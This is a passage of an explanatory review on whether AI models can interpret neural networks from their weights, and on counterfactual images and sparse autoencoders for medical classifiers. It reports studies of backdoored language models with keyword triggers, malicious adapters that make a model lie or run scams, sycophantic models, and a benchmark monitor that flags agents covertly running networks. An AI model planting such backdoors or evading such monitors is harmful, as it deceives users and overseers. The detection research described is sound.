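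The programmer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can draw these heatmaps, and argued that the models are not superhuman at reading weights. A person can recognise Breakout or Pac-Man from the picture. But Astra had to find the pattern in a list of about 17,000 numbers without tools, which a person could hardly do.

### Three new games

To test whether Astra had understood more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiments. They kept the same board, channels and prompt, and asked Astra about each network three times.

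In the first game, the agent is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that moves along the bottom row and fires upwards. Astra correctly described an agent that moves down and sideways through moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It also found that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing. But it missed that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

The second was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "no-op" action, which normally means doing nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in every run, but it wrongly inferred that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the no-op action. An earlier network, trained for much less time, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt, which is good evidence that it was reading the layout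 rather than recalling a familiar game.

In the third game, the agent stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below. Astra worked this out in one of three runs. It reasoned that if the agent never leaves its row but the weights for "up" and "down" are strong and specialised, those actions must do something other than move it. Astra gave this explanation a confidence of 64%. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch. It did not notice in any run that a missed shot reappears on the other side of the board.

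Some of these mistakes matter more than others. A network that only has to dodge bullets may contain no information about who fired them, but the network for Whac-A-Mole must contain the rule it uses to hit moles. Finding that rule requires following the weights from a hole on the board through the hidden neurons to an action, and a heatmap of the first layer does not show that path.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

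Kundu tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that play Atari games by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory. These inputs do not form a picture, since one byte might hold the ball's horizontal position and the next something unrelated. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man.

Claude correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights. It often relied on published maps of each game's memory, remembered from its training, to say what those bytes meant. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but did not remember a map that fitted them.

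In a different test, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to networks for four simple control tasks, so that network size would not reveal the task. By accident, this made them the same size as the original network for LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same habit with image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights as text and had no tools. Some of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs with four classes of vehicles and six of animals. Claude recognised the collection and noticed that the weights into the last layer separated the vehicles (outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9) from the animals.

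Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new position but kept the standard list of names, so it described the outputs for automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. In a separate session, with the outputs in their standard order, Claude correctly explained that the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member of a pair is which.

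Claude failed even more clearly on a classifier of satellite photographs. Although the classifier was 99.57% accurate, Claude concluded that it classified animals. Claude correctly linked a "dark green" feature to one of the outputs, but named that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

Ahmed ran most tests only once and does not claim to refute the MIT post, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply would be hard for anyone. But Claude often got the arithmetic right and then supplied a meaning from the best-known examples it could remember. This is a problem for anyone looking for features without names, because something new that a network had found in a medical image would have no such example.

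### What changes when the model can use code

AI models analyse a network better when they can calculate with its weights, even if they still aren't allowed to run it. In the language-model experiments, they looked for copying heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, a copying head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. This only works if a head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so that the copying head can find a token marked "A".

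One attention head can only use another's output if their weights fit together, and multiplying their weight matrices shows whether they do. Kundu tested this with Claude on three small language models after removing the parts that convert characters to and from activations. Claude's candidates for the copying head included the real one in all 15 runs. But when asked what language each model had learned from, Claude said "English" all 15 times, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese written in Latin letters.

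Nobody had suggested the method to Claude, or to Astra in the MIT experiment, but it comes from work that Elhage and other researchers published in 2021. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda therefore described the MIT result as Astra being surprisingly good at old-school interpretability research, not "anything spooky". Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably developed the ability only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people. Goworek and colleagues largely agree, but reply that a model can be useful without being superhuman, since much of the work of inspecting features is repetitive.

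Kundu also repeated the task that Astra had failed, telling a sycophantic language model from an honest one. In each of three pairs, one model had learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude measured how strongly each attention head copied answer labels such as "A" or "3", and chose the model that copied more as the sycophantic one. It was right in all six runs, but there were only three pairs, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Kundu also gave Claude the vocabulary and the weights that link the vocabulary to the activations, and it is unclear from the MIT post whether Astra had these.

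Claude was less successful at finding where the behaviour was. None of the heads it named from reading 100 million weights passed Kundu's test, which required a head to pay much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. Once Claude could see attention patterns from running the network on a few prompts of its own, all six of its choices passed.

### WeightBench

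*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure these abilities more systematically. It has 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Ten are reading tasks, in which agents may use code but may not run the network. These include finding copying heads and working out what concept a model learned in a later round of training.

That rule is hard to enforce because running a network and analysing one both consist mainly of multiplying by weight matrices. Limiting the amount of arithmetic would not help, since some legitimate analyses need more than a run does. The benchmark therefore tracks where each number came from. It flags a calculation that multiplies activations by a weight matrix, applies an operation such as ReLU, and then multiplies by another weight matrix. The researchers tried 29 ways of cheating, and the system flagged 28 of them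 and blocked the other. The benchmark also rearranges the weights of each network, without changing what it computes, to prevent agents from relying on memory.

For repairs, the score combines how well the edit worked with what it cost:

$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23 D}\,(1 - 0.1u)\left(1 - 0.1\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)$$

*S*⁺ is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, *D* is the damage to the network's other abilities, *u* is the size of the edit, and *E*/*E*ₘₐₓ is the share of the computing budget used. An edit that achieves 80% of the possible improvement but reduces the network's other abilities by 10% scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, before the smaller deductions for size and computing. In reading tasks, *S*⁺ is accuracy.

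| Average score | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.928 | 0.744 | 0.470 |
| Writing from scratch | 0.863 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| Repairing | 0.571 | 0.404 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible repairs | 0.260 | 0.492 | 0.181 |

These scores are lower bounds because suspicious runs, which nobody had yet reviewed, counted as zero. GPT-6.1 Sol also skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. Its reading score is high, but reading a network well enough to change it appears to be much harder. The agents also had to judge whether a network lacked an ability or had it but something was blocking it. Marasini and colleagues report that the Claude models did no better at this than random guessing.

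### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that AI systems could find hidden problems in a model without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this idea. They trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them with examples that taught them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to identify the poisoned one. It could open the files but not run any code.

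Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training. When they appeared only in extra training at the end, it was right in 7 runs out of 10, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 17% of the time. The results probably differed because the researchers trained the first poisoned model separately from the clean one, so the two models' weights were very different. The second poisoned model was the clean model with small changes spread over all its weights.

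Astra never found the keyword in either model. Its evidence against the first model was that some tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text had trained weights, while in the clean model the weights for those tokens still looked untouched. This was a real trace of the attack, but Astra mistook the tokens for the trigger. They had probably appeared in the gibberish that the model learned to write. Astra also wrongly concluded that the second model had learned to stop early.

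The researchers also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two made the model lie or run a scam, and two gave it a harmless personality. Shown one of each, Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but they may not have been, because the four adapters form only four such pairs. Astra couldn't describe what the malicious adapters did. When adapters made the model misbehave only after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 runs at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, and it identified neither the keyword nor the behaviour.

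A real audit would be even harder, because an auditor may have only one model and no idea whether anything is wrong with it. Astra knew that one of the two models was bad and had a clean one for comparison. With today's methods, an auditor might be able to read the weights of two models to decide which to examine first.

### Turning a network back into a program

The most complete explanation in this work is of a Breakout network that Astra wrote directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two neurons in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so its neurons act as on/off switches.

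Goworek and colleagues gave these weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and to Astra, in separate folders, along with the game's rules and source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network or simulate the game. Within about six minutes, each had written a Python program meant to play the same way as the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Across 1,000 games, the two programs and the network each averaged 502.9 points.

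The models could do the same for weaker networks written by other AI systems, including their mistakes. They also succeeded with Astra's network without being told anything about the game. In these cases the program accounts for everything the network did in the test.

This was possible because each network began as a program. An AI system decided on a strategy, gave each neuron a job and chose weights to do it. The computer scientist Andreas Maier makes the same point about the MIT results. The history of the models supports it, because they learned to write a strategy as code before they learned to turn the code into weights. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31.

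Training produces a very different kind of network. The trained Breakout network uses nearly all its weights, which have a typical size of 0.08, compared with 10 for the few that Astra set. No one chose what each neuron would do, so many of them may contribute a little to each decision. The researchers translated only networks written by AI systems, so their success is only weak evidence about whether a trained network contains a short program.

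Nobody knows a short list of rules for recognising handwritten digits, much as Lillicrap and Kording said of recognising everyday objects. When Astra had to write a network for this task without seeing any images, the network got 49.6% of digits right on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0% right, and training a network of the same size gets 96.7%. Much of what training adds comes from details in the data that Astra could not state as rules.

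Networks written by AI systems could still help test interpretability methods. The correct explanation of each network is fully known, as it was for the artificial neurons used to test MAIA, so researchers could check whether a method finds it. Goworek and colleagues add that researchers would have to show that a method that works on these networks also works on trained ones.

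## Altered images that show what a medical classifier responds to

Researchers have turned some networks written by AI systems into short programs, but this is much harder to do with a trained network that reads medical images. When doctors ask why such a classifier labelled an X-ray abnormal, they often get a heatmap, which shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch over the heart could indicate an enlarged heart or a pacemaker.

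Altered images can show whether a classifier is responding to the size of the heart in an X-ray or to a pacemaker. If the classifier's output rises when the heart is enlarged and stays the same when the pacemaker is removed, it is responding to heart size. Researchers call a real image altered in one respect a counterfactual image. Making one here requires a program that can change the heart without changing anything else.

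### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Heatmaps may not even show the right location. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India, compared the heatmaps of four vision-language models with the areas that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. The X-rays came from three public collections and an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, MAIRA-2 agreed best with the radiologists, followed by MedGemma-4B and two versions of LLaVA. But on typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates built from averaged data.

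A template is the same for every patient. Fluid around the lungs, for example, usually collects at the bottom of the chest, so a template that always marks the bottom will often overlap with the fluid. A model could score just as well by learning where a disease usually appears, without finding it in the image. The heatmaps of MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed the individual X-ray only in unusual cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average picture.

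The New Indian Express reports that the heatmaps became less accurate when the researchers removed information about the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Two radiologists preferred MedGemma's heatmaps to MAIRA-2's, possibly because broader heatmaps include the surrounding area, which radiologists need to see when judging how far a disease extends. So a heatmap can look convincing to a doctor without closely matching the marked area. Neither looking convincing nor matching closely shows that the highlighted area affected the model's answer.

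Ordinary classifiers have similar trouble. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Across 520 findings, this happened 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for another. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it was inside the area 88.8% of the time. The better network reached 96.4% on enlarged hearts at one hospital, but the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so marking the same spot on every image would probably work well too. An earlier comparison also found that heatmaps located disease less well than radiologists did. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* notes that some clinics were already using heatmaps for quality assurance.

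*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers hid one patch of an X-ray at a time and recorded which patches changed a model's answer. A faithful heatmap should highlight those patches, but it can only do so if the model uses the image. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports the same problem. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed the patch test, so the fault lay with the vision-language models' heatmaps rather than the test.

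Hiding part of an image removes everything in that patch at once, including the size, brightness and texture of whatever was there, so this method still shows only where the evidence is.

### How StylEx makes altered images

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used a Google method called StylEx to find out what eight medical classifiers respond to. Like the method in the mugshot study, StylEx uses an image generator to alter pictures. But each pair of altered mugshots could differ in several ways at once, and people had to work out which differences mattered. StylEx is designed to isolate the visual changes and show them one at a time. The paper calls each change an attribute.

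The researchers first train a classifier and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. They then train three other networks on the same images. An encoder *E* turns an image *X* into a list of numbers, a generator *G* turns the list back into an image, and a discriminator *D* tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in a preprint with the same title, give the training target:

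$$\min_{E,G}\ \max_{D}\ \big(L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{cls}}\big)$$

The first term rewards realism by training the generator and the discriminator against each other, as in the mugshot study. The second term measures how much the copy *G*(*E*(*X*)) differs from the original:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = |X - G(E(X))| + \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(X,\,G(E(X))\big)$$

The first part compares the two images pixel by pixel. LPIPS compares the activations they produce in another trained network, which better matches how similar the images look to people.

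An ordinary generator could do well on both terms and still leave out a faint detail that the classifier relies on. A copy of an eye might look perfect but lose a slight paleness at the edge of the eyelid. The third term penalises this by comparing the output of the classifier *C* for the two images:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(C(X),\,C(G(E(X)))\big) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the classifier's probability of class *k* for the original, and *q*ₖ is its probability for the copy. Suppose the classifier gives the original an 80% chance of showing disease and the copy only 60%. The term is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If the copy also gets 80%, the term is zero. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the original as an input, which makes that output easier to preserve in the copy.

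After training, the researchers look for attributes among 5,952 internal coordinates, the numbers that control how the generator draws an image. They discard the first 2,048 because changing these tends to produce coarse and often unrealistic alterations. For each of 1,000 images, half from each class, they raise and lower each remaining coordinate by four times its standard deviation, regenerate the image, and record how the classifier's output changes.

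A coordinate counts as an attribute if changing it moves the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, usually about 10% in each class or 20% in one of them. The researchers adjusted the percentage by hand for each classifier so that about ten attributes remained. They also required the effect to reverse when they moved the coordinate the other way. If raising and lowering a coordinate both make disease look more likely, the altered images have probably become so unnatural that the classifier's output for them means little.

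### Eight classifiers and a panel of experts

Lang and colleagues chose some tasks that doctors can do from the images, such as spotting a cataract, and others that doctors are not trained to do. The photographs of the front of the eye came from a Los Angeles screening programme for people with diabetes, and the retinal photographs came from UK Biobank. The classifier that detects abnormal X-rays used images from India and the United States, and the one that predicts race used images from a Boston hospital.

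| Image | What the classifier predicts | AUC | Attributes found | Attributes the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | High HbA1c (poorly controlled blood sugar) | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
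| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race, as reported by the patient | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

The researchers said they would use only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, because explaining a classifier that has learned little is not very useful. Four of the eight classifiers fall below that threshold, and those for blood sugar and smoking are far below it. The AUCs also appear to have been measured on images the researchers used to decide when to stop training, which would make them slightly too high.

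The panels included a radiologist for the X-rays, two ophthalmologists for the eye images, machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and an expert on how people use computers. For each attribute, the panel saw the classifier's output and five images that changed back and forth as the attribute rose and fell. The doctors described the change first. The social scientists then read the doctors' notes and added their own explanations. Everyone reviewed the notes separately before discussing them.

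Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google blog post that also has the same title, list the panel's four categories:

- a known association
- an association known from the clinical literature that may deserve further statistical study
- a new association that needs investigation
- an association that probably reflects a confounder or another bias.

The categories record how the panel judged each attribute after looking at the images and reading earlier research. Nobody then measured the attributes in real patients, the kind of check that Ludwig and Mullainathan made with real mugshots. The names in this study are therefore hypotheses about what the classifiers detect, and any link to the body is a further hypothesis.

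### Signs that doctors already knew

For cataracts, StylEx found two signs that ophthalmologists already use: cloudy spokes that reach from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and a dimmer red reflex, the reddish glow of the retina through the pupil. On chest X-rays, the classifier's output for "abnormal" rose when the left ventricle, one of the heart's chambers, grew larger or when the area around the aorta widened.

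These attributes show that the method can find the right answer when people already know it. They serve the same purpose as the age test in the mugshot study.

Other attributes were known to doctors but do not define the condition. Wider retinal veins made the classifier more likely to predict that someone smoked, and narrower retinal arteries made it more likely to predict high blood pressure. Less prominent blood vessels in the conjunctiva, the thin membrane over the white of the eye, raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Even when a sign has a name, it can be hard to tell what the classifier has learned. Wide retinal veins are associated with heart disease, which is much more common in smokers, so the classifier may be detecting the disease rather than the smoking.

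Lang and colleagues did not list known signs beforehand and count how many StylEx recovered, so its successes don't show how many it missed.

### Possible new signs

HbA1c measures a person's average blood sugar over the past few months. In images altered with StylEx, a paler eyelid margin, the rim along which the lashes grow, raised the predicted chance of a high value. The panel suggested that the paleness might be a subtle effect of disease in the meibomian glands, which release oil along this rim. Such disease is more common in people with diabetes.

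Everyone in the dataset had diabetes, so the classifier was separating patients with worse blood sugar control from those with better control. A link between gland disease and diabetes in general does not show that the glands look different in these two groups. The panel also considered makeup, medication and irritants, and suggested repeating the analysis separately by age and sex. The whole classifier predicts HbA1c only weakly (AUC 0.702), and Lang and colleagues warn against using the paleness by itself for screening.

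The heatmaps of Poplin and colleagues had left open what a network uses to predict sex from retinal photographs. One possible answer is the visibility of the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. When these vessels became easier to see in the altered images, the retinal classifier was more likely to predict that the patient was male.

This was the opposite of what the panel expected from earlier research. The panel suggested that the men and women in UK Biobank might differ in rates of short-sightedness or in pigment at the back of the eye, both of which could affect how visible the vessels are. If so, the difference would be real in these photographs but might disappear or reverse in another population. Lang and colleagues still present the difference as a physiologically plausible, previously unknown sign.

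The attribute is also only one of six that StylEx found for sex, and the panel did not discuss the other five. Changing this attribute often moves the classifier's output by more than 0.15, but that does not show how much of the classifier's AUC of 0.939 depends on it. To find out, somebody would have to measure how visible the choroid is in real photographs and test how well that predicts sex without the classifier.

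A third attribute, corneal arcus, is a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring lowered the predicted HbA1c. Doctors had expected the opposite, because HbA1c also tends to rise with age. Researchers who knew the screening programme suggested that this happened because the programme refers patients with severe eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be the healthier ones. They plotted HbA1c and rates of eye disease against age in the dataset, and the plots supported this explanation. Without this knowledge of the dataset, somebody might have concluded that the ring was a sign of good health.

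### Eyeliner, exposure and collarbones

Thicker, darker eyeliner raised the classifier's predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely than men to wear eyeliner. The classifier had learned to use makeup as a cue to sex and perhaps age.

Lang and colleagues trained most of the classifiers to predict two possible confounders, sex and whether the patient was over 60, alongside the main task. They also trained the generator to preserve all three outputs, so they could check whether an attribute that changed the main output changed the others too. More eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female.

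This can warn of confounding but does not prove it. A real sign of low haemoglobin would also be more common in women, so it might move both outputs. The eyeliner case is clear because people know that makeup does not change the blood. The same pattern would be ambiguous for an attribute that nobody recognises. The method can also check only for confounders that somebody thought of and recorded.

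In another example, a classifier was more likely to call a chest X-ray abnormal when the image was made darker. The panel's explanation was that hospitals X-ray very ill patients in bed, with portable equipment, and that the exposure of these images varies more. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its results describe darker, overexposed images, while its summary refers to underexposure.

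The result for race was harder to explain. The predicted chance that a patient was Black rose when the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. Collarbones usually appear higher in bedside X-rays, taken from front to back, than in standard ones, taken from back to front with the patient standing. The panel expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays, because studies report that they are admitted to hospital more often. That would have linked higher collarbones to Black patients, the opposite of what StylEx showed.

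Bedside X-rays made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients, so a lower collarbone was weak evidence that the patient was Black. This difference could explain why collarbone position mattered, but it is much too small to explain the classifier's accuracy. Across all the groups in the dataset, standard X-rays made up about 31% of the images of Black patients and 25% of everyone else's. Predicting from the type of X-ray alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, compared with the classifier's 0.961.

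Two other attributes affected the prediction of race. More lung volume at the top of the chest made the classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. The panel thought this was probably a confounder, related to lung disease and to differences in who gets a diagnosis. More visible bones made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was Black. Some studies have found differences in average bone density between racial groups, but the panel noted that nutrition or the environment could cause these differences, and it declined to call the attribute biological.

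Banerjee and colleagues' networks predicted race almost as well when the X-rays contained less information about bone density. The two studies used different classifiers and datasets, but both results could be true of one classifier. An altered image shows that a cue can change the output, but not that the classifier needs that cue, because other cues may carry the same information.

### Embryos and skin lesions

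Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built a similar method, DISCOVER, and applied it to embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Medical Xpress' *Computational method sheds light on how AI helps doctors decipher medical images* (2024) describes the study, which Oded Rotem and colleagues published in *Nature Communications*. The company AIVF supplied microscope images of thousands of embryos, which its embryologists had ranked by features such as size. A classifier learned to predict the embryos' visual quality about as well as an expert.

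The researchers then trained an image generator and required each of its components to affect the classifier's output and control a different part of the image. They changed one component at a time to produce images of the same embryo that differed in one property. Some components changed the embryo's size or its outer layer of cells, both of which embryologists already use to judge quality. Another changed the structure of the inner cavity, which embryologists call blastocyst density.

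The university's announcement describes this as a new property that the AI identified without guidance. But Daniela Gilboa, an embryologist and the head of AIVF, says that blastocyst density was already known to be important and that clinics rarely use it because it is hard to measure by eye. So the feature already had a name, but clinics lacked a good way to measure it. The classifier predicts a visual assessment of quality, so the result does not show that selecting embryos by density would lead to more pregnancies.

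Another method is to change all the features that affect a classifier's output at once. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from spots that resemble it. The researchers generated versions of each image that a classifier would score as more or less likely to be melanoma, and dermatologists described the differences.

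The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment within the spot, which dermatologists also use. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and lighting, so a classifier that relies on it may fail in another clinic. The researchers applied the same procedure to several classifiers, so they could compare what each relied on.

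Lang and colleagues argue that methods which turn an image of one class into another can't separate the individual changes. The most striking or familiar change may hide the rest. If a melanoma becomes both darker and slightly rougher, a dermatologist may mention only the colour. StylEx and DISCOVER reduce this problem by showing changes separately, but they may miss changes that matter only in combination.

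### Cues that altered images can miss

Suppose a classifier calls an X-ray abnormal only when it shows both a large heart and fluid in the lungs. In an X-ray with neither, enlarging the heart or adding fluid alone does not change the classification. A search that changes one coordinate at a time would find both cues only if enough of the test images already contained one of them.

StylEx can also miss cues that are individually small. If 50 independent cues each moved the output by 0.02, together they could move it from 0 to 1, but none would reach the threshold of 0.15. StylEx would then find no attributes, even though the classifier worked well. The race classifiers of Banerjee and colleagues may have relied partly on many small cues. Lowering the threshold would include smaller cues but give the panel far more images to review, and the panel already lacked the time to discuss all 42 attributes.

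The generator can also show only what it can draw, and it may not accurately reproduce the fine detail from which the networks of Banerjee and colleagues could predict race. The term *L*cls is meant to make it preserve whatever the classifier uses, but it only compares outputs. Because the generator receives the classifier's original output, it could in principle lose the real cue and restore the output by drawing a different one. For example, it might leave out the paleness of an eyelid and add a little eyeliner. The attributes would then show what the classifier can respond to rather than what it relied on in the original photograph. The reconstruction term discourages such substitutions, but it would penalise a faint one only slightly.

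Lang and colleagues say the type of generator they used works well on standardised images, such as X-rays, but can struggle with photographs that vary in background, pose and distance, like skin photographs taken in a clinic. The generators also need a lot of data and computing power. Each took eight days to train on four of Google's specialised chips.

The panel discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes. One expert in each field chose them, partly by how clearly visible the change was and whether it looked physiologically plausible. This saved time and removed duplicates, but it favoured attributes that people could recognise, which makes it harder to find features without names.

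Lang and colleagues report that some altered images showed a change that experts could see but could not clearly describe or explain. Researchers could test such an attribute in patients without naming it if experts who had studied the altered images agreed on which real images showed it.

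## Sparse features in medical image models

StylEx starts from a classifier's output and looks for visual changes that alter it. Researchers can also start inside the network, by collecting the images that most activate a neuron or feature and looking for what they have in common. In medical imaging, experts did this by eye before anyone used an AI system to do it.

### Mammogram neurons named by experts

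Wu, Peck and colleagues, in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), studied four networks trained only to tell cancer from no cancer. Two radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, reviewed 134 neurons by looking at the mammogram patches that most activated each one and writing down what they saw. Many neurons responded to things radiologists look for, such as calcified blood vessels or thin lines radiating from a mass. Others responded to a mixture of signs or had no clear connection with cancer, but the paper does not report how many.

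In a companion paper, *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a different network to sort patches into normal, benign and malignant. Its last layer of image filters has 2,048 neurons, too many to review, so the researchers chose the 20 neurons per class, 60 in total, that most often influenced a decision. They measured influence by multiplying a neuron's highest activation on an image by its weight for the class.

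A radiologist and a medical physicist examined all 60 neurons. At least one of them could name a medical sign for 45, and neither could for the other 15. The researchers compared the names with radiologists' reports on mammograms they had held back. For the most influential neuron in each image, the similarity in wording averaged 0.627, where 1 would mean identical words. They give no score for mismatched names and reports, so it is hard to say how good 0.627 is. They also did not test whether the names could be used to predict which new patches activate each neuron. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method could reveal unknown signs of less well-understood diseases, but they did not investigate whether any of the 15 unnamed neurons represented such a sign.

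### Names written by MedGemma

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, far more than two experts can review. Two recent studies therefore used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, to name them. Both follow much the same steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations for a large collection of images.
2. Collect the images that most activate each feature.
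3. Have MedGemma write a short description of what these images share.
4. Give MedGemma the description again, in a separate test, to see whether it matches the right images.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied this to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports that represents each X-ray with 512 numbers. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, about 30% of them dead. In the test, MedGemma received a feature's description and equal numbers of X-rays that did and did not activate the feature, and had to sort the X-rays into those two groups, so guessing would be right half the time.

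Only 21 distinct descriptions scored above 70%. The best, which mentioned severe fluid in the lungs and trapped air, scored 82%. Scores fell when the researchers paired descriptions with the wrong features, so the descriptions contain some information about the features.

Renzulli and colleagues compare the 21 descriptions with two for MedCLIP's original 512 numbers, but the autoencoder had about 5,700 live features and so roughly 11 times as many chances to succeed. A larger share of the autoencoder's features reached high scores, which is better evidence in its favour. Its features were also slightly more specific. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's correlations were spread over 14 labels, with an even spread giving 3.81. The average was 2.38 for the original numbers and 2.25 for the autoencoder's features.

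Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They studied two models, BiomedParse, which was built for medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, but MedGemma named only the 100 from each that scored highest on this measure:

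$$M = C\left(1-\frac{H}{\log K}\right)$$

*C* is the average overlap in visible organs between pairs of the ten images that most activate the feature. If one image shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another shows the liver, spleen and a kidney, they share two of four organs, an overlap of 0.5. *H* is the entropy of the organ counts, and *K* is the number of organ labels, 121. A feature scores high if its images all show the same few organs.

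MedGemma wrote a description of each feature from five varied images and their recorded details, such as scan type, body part and facts about the patient. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same five images and ranked five descriptions, one written for that feature and four for other features. Random ranking would put the right description first 20% of the time and give it an average rank of 3.

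| Rank of the right description | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 83 |
| Second | 17 | 11 |
| Third to fifth | 13 | 6 |
| Average rank | 1.48 | 1.26 |

The judge therefore preferred a wrong description for 30 of the BiomedParse features and 17 of the DINOv3 features. The tested features were the ones most likely to succeed. A feature that responds to something unrelated to particular organs would have a low *M* and would not have been given to MedGemma. The scans also showed normal anatomy, so the study could not have found a new sign of disease.

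The test is also fairly easy. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so "CT of the abdomen" could outrank "MRI of the knee" without identifying what distinguishes this feature from other abdominal ones. And because the judge saw the same images as the namer, a high rank doesn't show that the description fits new images.

Wesp and colleagues included a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, the control that Heap and colleagues recommend. Autoencoders could reconstruct up to 91.5% of the variance in its activations, but their features predicted anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.907 for the trained model's full activations. This is good evidence that the trained model had learned some anatomy. But they left the random copy out of the naming test, so we don't know how well MedGemma's descriptions of its features would have scored.

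### The share of features without a usable name

Neither study gives a good estimate of how many features lack a name. A better source is *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), in which Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues tried to describe nearly every feature in an autoencoder for MAIRA-2. MAIRA-2 is the model that writes chest X-ray reports and whose heatmaps were no more accurate than simple templates on typical cases.

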